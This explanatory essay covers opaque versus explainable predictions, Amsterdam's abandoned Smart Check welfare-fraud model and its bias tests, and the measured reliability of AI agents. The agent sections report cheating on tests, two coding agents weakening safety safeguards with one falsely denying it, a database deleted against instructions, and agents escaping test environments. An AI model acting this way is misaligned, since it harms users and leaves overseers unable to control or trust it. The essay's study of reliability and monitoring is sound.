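This reply works when people need a good prediction and somebody can check whether the predictions come true. A sepsis alarm clearly meets both conditions, because the patient and the nurse want it to be accurate and the hospital finds out within days who became ill. Epic's first sepsis model was a simple formula that its customers could inspect, but they would have been better off with an opaque model that worked.

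Defending AI by comparison with medicine also requires the kind of evidence that drugs have. A drug trial compares treated patients with similar untreated ones and reports who took part. Few AI systems have been tested as strictly, so the comparison supports testing a black box properly before using it.

The reply fails for CK because a credit score that is accurate on average can still be wrong about her if the agency has mixed up her records with someone else's. She is the person most likely to notice the mistake, but only if she knows which facts affected her score. The lender may never find out, because it learns whether people pay their bills only if it accepts them. An explanation that lets people contest refusals is therefore one of the few ways to discover wrong ones.

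Which need applies depends on how the prediction is used, so both can arise in the same hospital. A hospital that uses an opaque model to send a nurse to a patient's bedside mainly needs evidence that the model works. If it uses the same model to deny someone an intensive-care bed, the patient's family can reasonably ask for a reason they can dispute.

### People are opaque too

Defenders of AI also point out that people cannot see into their own minds very well. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the researchers secretly handed participants the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the switch, and many explained a choice they had not made, some by citing features that only the rejected face had. A language model's written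 reasoning can similarly misstate how the model reached its answer.

This is a good answer to anyone who demands a complete explanation of how a model works, since nobody asks loan officers to explain what their neurons did. But it does not show that refused customers should go without reasons. If a loan officer says an applicant was refused for earning less than €20,000, the applicant can produce a payslip, and a manager can check whether the bank has such a rule. The reason is useful because other people can test it, even though the officer's mood may also have affected the decision.

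A company can rerun a model on the same application with a different address in seconds, as many times as it likes, whereas a loan officer can't forget an application and judge it afresh. In this respect, a company has less excuse than a person for leaving its decisions unexplained. CK could not run this test because Dun & Bradstreet kept the model private. A data protection authority could use the power the CJEU described to request enough information to run it for her.

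## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted it to be more accurate than its caseworkers, easy to explain and fair to every group. The city was much more open than Dun & Bradstreet, giving journalists the model's code and running their tests on real data. It began work in 2019 and gave up in November 2023, after a live trial in which the model was no better than the caseworkers at finding problems and seemed to be biased.

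### The childcare benefits scandal

Amsterdam was careful because the national government's carelessness had led to a scandal over childcare benefits. In 2019 the Dutch public learned that the government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed the benefits. Over six years, officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families into debt, and the government resigned in 2021. This account comes from Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), part of a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

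Amsterdam had used a crude scorecard of its own, which treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors for fraud. The city's investigators can demand bank records, summon people to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. An investigation can also delay payments that people badly need. More than half of the investigations into applications found no wrongdoing.

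Missing an error can hurt the applicant too, because people who are overpaid have to repay the money. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city wanted to keep vulnerable people out of debt rather than catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city expected Smart Check to spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

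### Inputs, model and training data

In the old process, a caseworker read each application and sent suspicious ones to the investigations department. Smart Check was meant to take over this first screening. It used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age. They also tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes, which can indicate a person's ethnic group.

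The model was an explainable boosting machine, which has a separate curve for each input. The software reads a number of points off each curve, adds them up and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. A caseworker can see how much a fourth address raises someone's score, so this is the kind of readable model Rudin recommends. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigations department. One employee there checked whether the case was worth investigating, another investigated it, and a third, from the income department, made the final decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register.

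The training data had more serious flaws than the model. They came from 3,400 past investigations, so they covered only people who had already aroused suspicion. In *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports found that more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city also admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

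### The Participation Council's objections

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates, advised the city to stop it. City staff had first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, about two years after work began.

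Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, lists three objections from the council. The council thought that treating age as a risk factor was discriminatory. It also thought that processing so much personal data was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. And it worried that the city was using algorithms on its residents without transparency or democratic control.

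The city acted on the objection data scientists could fix, removing age and some other inputs, and continued with the project. But the complaint about proportionality was about whether to build the model at all. The advisory council could only give advice on that question, and it stopped taking part. Even the elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the live trial was due to start.

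Consulting welfare recipients earlier might have helped, because they know things that a bias test leaves out, such as how much harm a delayed payment does. Safeguards offered afterwards may not be enough. In a study of benefit recipients described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased their trust in AI and did not change their basic rejection of it. The study recommends involving vulnerable groups in the design.

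### The bias tests before launch

European privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records. Lighthouse Reports therefore sent its code to city officials, who ran it and returned totals. The totals for the first version of the model give four ways to compare Dutch citizens with other applicants:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
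| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the measure in the second row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Non-Dutch applicants did about 30% worse by that measure. The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the measure in the last row, since flags on them were more likely to be mistakes. The city rejected this last measure as too focused on efficiency.

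The city also ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Unusually, the city then measured its caseworkers in the same way. They had the opposite biases, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

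### How reweighting works

To correct the bias against migrants, the city reweighted the training data, which means making some past cases count more than others. An invented example shows the idea. Suppose a city has records of 200 investigations, half of them of Western nationals and half of non-Western nationals. Investigators found errors in 40 of the Western cases and 60 of the non-Western ones. In a common version of the method, the weight for each type of case is the number expected if nationality and errors were unrelated, divided by the actual number:

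| | Actual cases | Expected cases | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, error | 40 | 50 | 1.25 |
| Western, no error | 60 | 50 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, error | 60 | 50 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, no error | 40 | 50 | 1.25 |

Suppose that 60 of the non-Western nationals and 20 of the Western ones have had several addresses, and that within each group these people have the same error rate as the rest. Without weights, the error rate is 55% among people with several addresses (44 of 80) and 47% among everyone else (56 of 120). A model that uses only addresses, not nationality, and flags any risk above 50% will flag everyone with several addresses, including 24 non-Western nationals and 12 Western ones whom it flags wrongly.

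With the weights, the error rate is 50% whether or not people have had several addresses, so addresses don't help the model make predictions. The city needs people's nationalities to set the weights, but the finished model does not use nationality.

On past data, Amsterdam's reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western nationals, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew, as expected from the conflict between fairness criteria in the COMPAS case. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, a gap the city had not tested for, and this grew too.

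Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing results by nationality would not protect smaller groups such as migrant women, or migrant women in particular neighbourhoods. Even testing for this is hard, because five yes-or-no characteristics divide people into 32 groups, so a trial with 1,600 applicants would average only 50 people per group.

### The live pilot

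The city ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. These biases were the reverse of the first version's and matched the caseworkers'.

Lighthouse Reports also found that the model led to more investigations than before, although the city had wanted fewer, and that its flags were right about as often as the caseworkers' had been. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that in the city's own evaluation, the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because more investigations with the same success rate would mean more false positives. The city could not cleanly compare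 the two methods because Smart Check had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot.

The gap between men and women can reasonably be called "inconclusive". If half the applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 10% of them, that would be 80 men, and a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 women. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in six. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size, the city would have needed about 6,400 applications, four times as many as it had. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing, which might have been nearly long enough.

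Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot instead. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a trial of an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city council backed him the following April.

### Why the correction did not hold

Nobody has established the cause, but several explanations can be checked against the results.

The threshold was almost certainly too low. About half the people in the training data warranted investigation, so a score of 0.56 meant odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27 to 1. If only 3% of ordinary applicants warrant investigation, and applicants are otherwise like the people in the training data, the odds fall to 1.27 × 3/97, or about 0.04 to 1. A score of 0.56 would then mean a 4% chance that an applicant warranted investigation, and the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.98 to get the 56% chance it seemed to want. This explains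 why the model flagged so many people, but not why its bias changed direction.

The city's fairness measure, the share of each group wrongly flagged, also depends on how many people in the group have done nothing wrong. The rates in the first table imply that about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants did not warrant investigation. A model that flagged 25% of these Dutch applicants and 33% of these non-Dutch applicants would pass the city's test, because it would wrongly flag 13% of each group as a whole. Among live applicants, the share who have done nothing wrong may be 97%. If that holds for both groups, the same model would wrongly flag 24% of Dutch applicants and 32% of non-Dutch applicants. A model can therefore pass the test on past data and fail it in use even if its error rates stay the same. This effect would have hurt non-Dutch applicants, however, and in the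 pilot Dutch applicants fared worse.

The city may have reweighted the data too heavily, which could explain the result on nationality. But it never reweighted by sex, and on past data the reweighted model was still biased against men, so something else must have reversed that bias.

The most likely cause is how the city had collected its data. If caseworkers investigated Dutch people and women on weaker grounds, more of those investigations would have found nothing. A model trained on the results would then rate these groups as lower-risk, which fits the first version's biases. Reweighting balanced the results among people caseworkers had already chosen to investigate, but Smart Check had to score everyone who applied, and the balance might not hold for that wider group. Changes in who applied, chance, and differences in how staff judged the flagged cases may also have contributed.

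The city could have avoided much of this trouble by fully checking a random sample of applications. It could then have used the sample to estimate how common errors were in each group, to train the model, and to evaluate both the model and the caseworkers.

### Whether the process worked or the task was wrong

Amsterdam's defenders can argue that the process worked, because the city looked for bias, found it and stopped within months. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its own welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Amsterdam's project cost roughly €535,000, which is little compared with the damage done by the childcare benefits scandal. But the city could have learned more before putting applicants at risk. It had already run a test in which flags had no consequences, and it could have repeated that test with the reweighted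 model and new applications.

De Zwart thinks the city followed all the advice on responsible AI and still "continued with something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He objects to judging people by data on past behaviour, and would rather the city built an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't claim it. In November 2023 he told the city it had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk of unequal treatment.

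Dutch law strengthens this last argument considerably. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026) explains that a neutral-looking rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim and is suitable, necessary and proportionate. A rule that disadvantages a protected group without being effective is therefore discriminatory. An agency can test suitability by checking whether the algorithm finds more violations than the same number of random checks. Judging by Lighthouse Reports' figures, Smart Check would have struggled to pass this test.

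The city was therefore right to stop, but the task may still be possible to automate, because a model with better training data and a sensible threshold might do much better. Stopping left applicants with the caseworkers, whose biases the city had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said that going back to them was "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agrees that the old process was discriminatory, and says the council had always said so. If it is disproportionate for a model to screen everyone to find a 3% minority, it is hard to see why it is acceptable for a person to do it.

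### Since the pilot

Amsterdam has no plans to use AI on welfare applications again, and has made its enforcement milder. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit Beleidsregels Handhaving, Participatiewet, IOAW, IOAZ en Bbz 2021* (2024), failing to inform the city counts as a breach of duty only if it is deliberate and meant to misuse the benefit. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a draft letter to city councillors, announces a trial that adds random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to test whether bias affects who gets checked. Smart Check lacked this comparison. By mid-2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process and had disbanded the Participation Council.

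The city's openness has also had limits. In its Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, the city marks Smart Check as out of use but still claims that the model treats groups more equally than the old process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry does not explain what happened in the pilot.

Other Dutch agencies have worked on ways to test for bias without holding sensitive data. The student finance agency had checked a disproportionate share of students with a non-European migration background, and auditors examined its algorithm using personal records held by the national statistics office. Researchers at the government's economic forecasting bureau have since built a tool that lets a third party test an agency's algorithm without the agency seeing the sensitive data. Weerts notes that the statistics office has no records of religion or sexual orientation,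 so its data cannot reveal discrimination on those grounds.

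## AI agents, whose average success hides how reliable they are

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, such as searching a database, running code or issuing a refund. It takes these actions itself, whereas Amsterdam's Smart Check only produced scores and city employees decided what to do about them. Companies use agents to serve customers, write software and manage files, often with nobody checking each step.

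Developers usually report an agent's average success rate, which is the share of test tasks it completes. But two agents with the same average can differ greatly in how reliable they are. One might complete the same 90% of tasks every time and fail the rest, so its owner can learn which tasks not to give it. Another might have a 90% chance of completing any task, so it could fail at any of them on any attempt. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering to measure such differences.

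### Five runs of the same task

If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every run, it has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of succeeding five times in a row. An agent that always completes the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest would succeed five times in a row on 90% of all tasks. Agents that average 90% can therefore succeed five times in a row on anywhere from about 59% to 90% of tasks. An agent with the same chance of success on every run needs to succeed about 98% of the time to have a 90% chance of five straight successes.

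The right measure depends on the job. A programmer can run an agent five times and keep whichever version passes the tests, so one success in five is enough, but a customer who asks for a refund gets only one run.

Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency by running each task several times. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's consistency is the average over all tasks. With five runs, the possible scores are:

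| Successes in five runs | p | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

The formula measures only whether the result repeats, so a task that the agent always fails scores 1. Suppose two agents each succeed on 60% of their runs over ten tasks. The first always completes the same six tasks, so its consistency is 1, while the second completes each task three times in five and has a consistency of 0.04.

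Five runs per task can make an inconsistent agent look more consistent than it is. A task with a true success rate of 50% should score 0 for consistency, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average and can't score below 0.04.

### How the tests worked

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require steps such as browsing the web, reading files and running code, and people typically answer over 90% of them correctly. In τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated airline customer, follows the airline's rules and changes bookings in a database. It succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

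The team tested each agent in several ways:

1. They ran every task five times under the same conditions.
2. They had another model, GPT-4o, reword each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning.
3. They made the agent's tools fail with a probability of 20%, for instance by returning an error.
4. They changed the format of the tools and data, such as the names of fields.
5. They asked the agent after each task how confident it was of having succeeded.
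6. They had a language model check the record of each task for broken rules and judge how serious each violation was.

Where a model allowed it, the team turned off the randomness that language models use in choosing words. Some variation remained because busy servers do the same arithmetic in slightly different ways, and a tiny rounding difference can change a word. The agent may then take different steps.

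### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

The team grouped its twelve measures into four dimensions.

- Consistency combines the formula above with whether the agent takes similar actions each time and uses similar amounts of time and money.
- Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when the instructions change scores 0.9.
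- Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how much harm the violations do.

Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. Discrimination is the AUC from the sepsis tests, applied here to confidence. It is the chance that a task the agent completed had a higher confidence score than one it failed.

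The Brier score accounts for both parts. It averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), and the team subtracts this average from 1. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence scores 1 − (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²), or 0.79. If it reported 95% confidence when it succeeded and 30% when it failed, it would score 0.97.

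The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The team leaves safety out because an average could hide rare disasters.

### Small gains in two years

Accuracy rose a lot over 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, perhaps because GAIA's open-ended questions leave more ways to go wrong. The models of all three companies had similar scores.

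The agents' main weakness was inconsistency. Agents that completed a task on one run often failed it on another. They usually chose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suggests that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways.

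Most models scored near the maximum when agents faced broken tools or altered data formats. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, and how much varied greatly between models. Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern counterintuitive, since a technical fault seems a bigger obstacle than a new phrasing. One possible reason is that an error message alerts the agent to a fault, but nothing alerts it when it misreads a request. The newest models handled rewording modestly better.

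Calibration did improve noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's, and the newest models broke far fewer of the airline's rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and serious violations were rare. Discrimination, meaning how well a model's confidence separates its successes from its failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. Users of those models can trust the average confidence more than before, but still can't use the confidence on individual tasks to pick out the failures.

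The criticism that AI is brittle is therefore partly out of date. These agents rarely break when a date format changes, the kind of small change that critics of older systems had in mind. But they are still sensitive to wording, and they still give different results when the same task is repeated unchanged.

### How far the results reach

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the two benchmarks they used cover a small part of what agents do. They also ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different scaffold might give different results. The language model that judged violations can make mistakes. Turning off randomness may have made the agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use.

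The airline test also has only 26 tasks, so each is worth almost four percentage points of accuracy, and small differences between models mean little. Removing the 24 faulty airline tasks improved predictability for nearly every agent, because a faulty answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident.

The measures are not quite independent of capability, although the team describes them that way. If an agent always reports its average success rate as its confidence, raising that rate from 70% to 95% increases its Brier-based score from 0.79 to 0.95, even though it has become no better at spotting its failures. This bias favours recent models, which makes their small overall gains more striking.

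The study also doesn't compare the agents' consistency with people's, so its results don't show whether an agent is less consistent than the staff it might replace. Two people at an airline's call centre may well give different answers to the same refund request.

The newest models in the study, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, date from April and May 2026, and all three companies have since released stronger ones. The best evidence on later models comes from tests that measure success rather than consistency.

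### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve that relates the time people take to an agent's chance of completing the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent an even chance of success. It measures how hard a task the agent can do, not how long the agent works.

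*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025 and was doubling about every 3.6 months. Agents can therefore do more than trivial jobs.

Progress has been less complete on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the results useful. Within a year, though, the best models had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

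A 50% horizon is a poor guide for anyone who needs a task done correctly the first time. METR also calculates 80% horizons, which are much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) notes from METR's report that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. The two figures for GPT-5 allow a rough extrapolation. METR's curve is logistic, so the logarithm of the odds of success falls linearly with the logarithm of task length. The odds are 1 to 1 at 137 minutes and 4 to 1 at 25 minutes. Extending the line gives a 90% horizon (odds of 9 to 1) of about 9 minutes and a 99% horizon (odds of 99 to 1) of about half a minute.

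These last two numbers are very uncertain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that, for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, length makes almost no difference to how hard they are for AI. A straight line therefore fits badly in this range, which is where GPT-5's higher-reliability horizons fall. Still, requiring high reliability shortens the usable task length by a large factor.

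In METR's data, GPT-5 also averaged about 50% on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. By Rabanser's formula, its consistency across them would be at least 0.67. An owner who found out which tasks the agent always completes and which it always fails could use it far more safely than the 50% figure suggests.

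The horizons are less certain than the trend. In early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval was 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had too few long tasks (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the times humans need for the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

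Agents can also cheat on tests. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs. If a test checks only the final answer, an agent that cheats can appear more capable than it is, and the result doesn't show its owner how it will behave on a job where there is no hidden answer to find.

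### Agents at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published figures on what its agents do for its own researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention, grouped by how long a person would have needed:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
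| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates at least doubled in seven months, but OpenAI's agents still needed help with most tasks of a few hours, while METR's best public models had an even chance of completing tasks of up to 27 hours. The results differ partly because METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while real work depends on earlier conversations and unwritten preferences. OpenAI's measure also counts an agent as unsuccessful if a researcher had to step in.

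Success depended more on the kind of work than on its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that required watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that required writing the code that runs models for users. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents over the year, so the figures do not isolate improvements in the agents.

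In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses these data and similar data from Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's horizons are badly misleading about real work. The ratios Naam reports imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while an extrapolation from benchmark scores gives 26.7 hours for the best models.

The gap is real, but its size is doubtful. A logistic curve through the two October figures in the table also reaches 80% at about 15 minutes, which is far outside the range of the data. The estimate is so short because success at OpenAI fell by only 11 points when task length doubled. Some tasks probably fail because the request was unclear or impossible, and shortening them would not help. For a company deciding what to delegate, a success rate for each kind of task is more useful than a single horizon.

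### Whether capability brings reliability

Many developers would reply that reliability needs no separate attention, because a capable enough agent will be reliable. They have a good case, since an agent that completes every task is perfectly consistent, and high accuracy limits how erratic an imperfect agent can be. If an agent's average success rate is a, its true consistency cannot be lower than (2a − 1)². The minimum is 0.04 for an agent that succeeds 60% of the time, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%.

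METR's results support them too. Its 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to "greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes", along with better reasoning and tool use. METR also finds that time horizons measured at 80% success have grown about as fast as those measured at 50%.

GPT-5's 80% horizon was about two and a half doublings shorter than its 50% horizon. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a rough estimate is that the best agents would need about nine months to go from completing a task half the time to completing it 80% of the time. Going from 50% to 99% would take eight doublings, or nearly two and a half years, if the curve kept its shape and the trend continued.

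Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would be reliable, but say that agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. They expect this to last because researchers keep designing harder tests as agents improve. Users also give agents harder tasks as they improve. Once an agent can reliably fix a small bug, its owner asks it to redesign the program, where it succeeds less often.

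The objection is right about any fixed job with a clear measure of success. An airline that wants an agent only to change seats can wait until agents are good enough, which may not take long. But the objection is wrong about agents in general, because people keep giving them work at the edge of what they can do. Some failures also have little to do with ability, such as when an agent deletes a database it should have left alone.

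### Rare failures that do lasting damage

In 2025 an AI coding assistant made by Replit deleted a customer's live database despite instructions not to. The same year OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without getting the required confirmation from its user. Each of these counts as one failed task in a success rate, just as a misspelt file name would.

A success rate counts all failures equally, even when some do far more damage than others. Suppose a company's agent handles 10,000 requests a month. In 1% of them it refunds €50 too much, which costs €5,000 in total. In one request it wipes a database that costs €500,000 to rebuild. The database failure costs 100 times as much as all the refund errors together, but it lowers the success rate by only 0.01 percentage points, while the refund errors lower it by a full point.

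Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure frequency and severity separately. The judging model rates the severity of each violation as low, medium or high, scored as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The team multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity, then subtracts the result from 1 to get a single safety score.

The combined score can still mislead. An agent that commits a minor violation in 8% of tasks scores 0.98 (1 − 0.08 × 0.25), and so does one that commits a grave violation in 2% of tasks (1 − 0.02 × 1). Most companies would much prefer the first agent. The scale also treats the worst possible violation as only four times as bad as a minor one, so a buyer is better off looking at frequency and severity separately and ignoring the combined score.

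Rare failures are also hard to find by testing. The airline benchmark runs each agent 130 times under ordinary conditions, so a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs has about a 1.3% chance of appearing. Even if 130 independent runs produced no serious violation, the true rate could be as high as 2.3%. Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to deaths in driverless cars. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, a rate far too low for a benchmark of this kind to check.

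Incident reports alone don't show how often agents fail. According to EconoTimes, California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which, the state says, the company's agents escaped their testing environments. Eighty could be a high rate or a low one, depending on how many tests OpenAI ran. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends using such reports to learn what causes failures, but calculating a rate only when someone has recorded the exposure, such as hours of work or the number of tool calls. Outsiders had the same problem with Cruise, which never published adequate mileage data.

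A company can limit the damage an agent does even if it can't measure how often the agent fails. The Replit customer had told the agent not to touch the database, but an agent can disregard an instruction. If it had lacked permission to delete anything, it could not have deleted the database, however unreliable it was. Pan and colleagues suggest describing an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's but giving the agent no more authority than untrusted software. Backups also help, as does asking a person to confirm any irreversible action.

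Agents must not be able to change these controls. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. The agents had treated routine instructions as permission to do so, and one then falsely denied what it had done. No customer was harmed, so measuring only damage would have missed the case, but an agent that weakens such safeguards makes everything it does later riskier. This is why Rabanser and colleagues count broken rules whether or not harm results.

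Using a second agent to check the first gives less protection than it seems to. If two agents each miss 10% of errors, and their misses are independent, only 1% of errors will get past both. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so the share that gets past both can be much closer to 10%.

An agent needs to be more reliable when no one checks its work before it takes effect. A programmer who reads every suggestion can benefit from an agent that is wrong one time in ten. When an agent issues refunds without review, its mistakes reach customers, and the company remains responsible for them. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, wrongly told a man that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline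 to pay.

### What evaluators can see inside an agent

Tests can't cover every situation, so evaluators also look for signs of how an agent reaches its decisions. Most current models write out their reasoning before they act. METR had access to this raw text, which users normally don't see, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. If the text shows that the agent plans to use a flaw in the test, evaluators have strong evidence of cheating, even when the final answer looks fine.

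The opposite inference, from innocent-looking text to an innocent process, is much weaker. Pan and colleagues warn that written reasoning can be unfaithful to the process that produced the conclusion. Newer models can also do more without writing anything down, so their written reasoning gives a monitor less evidence.

Interpretability tools try to read a network's internal activity. In a December 2026 update on its priorities, Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that a complete account of how a model works had proved difficult, and that it is shifting to work that could improve safety within 18 months. Translating internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, they can give evaluators a reason to investigate an agent, but evaluators still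 need to test it.

Outsiders usually have to judge a company's most advanced agents from what the company lets them see. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and not on Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also saw examples that the public version left out, which made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

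This conclusion is reassuring only for a while, because it depends on limited capability, which is changing fastest. An argument based on strong safeguards would hold for longer.

METR had a similar difficulty the next month, when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions about risk and list what was missing. That is better than a company's word alone, and Anthropic has a legitimate interest in keeping its methods secret. But readers can't check the reasoning, and much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator with the same access could at least show whether other experts would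 interpret it the same way.

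## The EU AI Act and the standards meant to make its criteria testable

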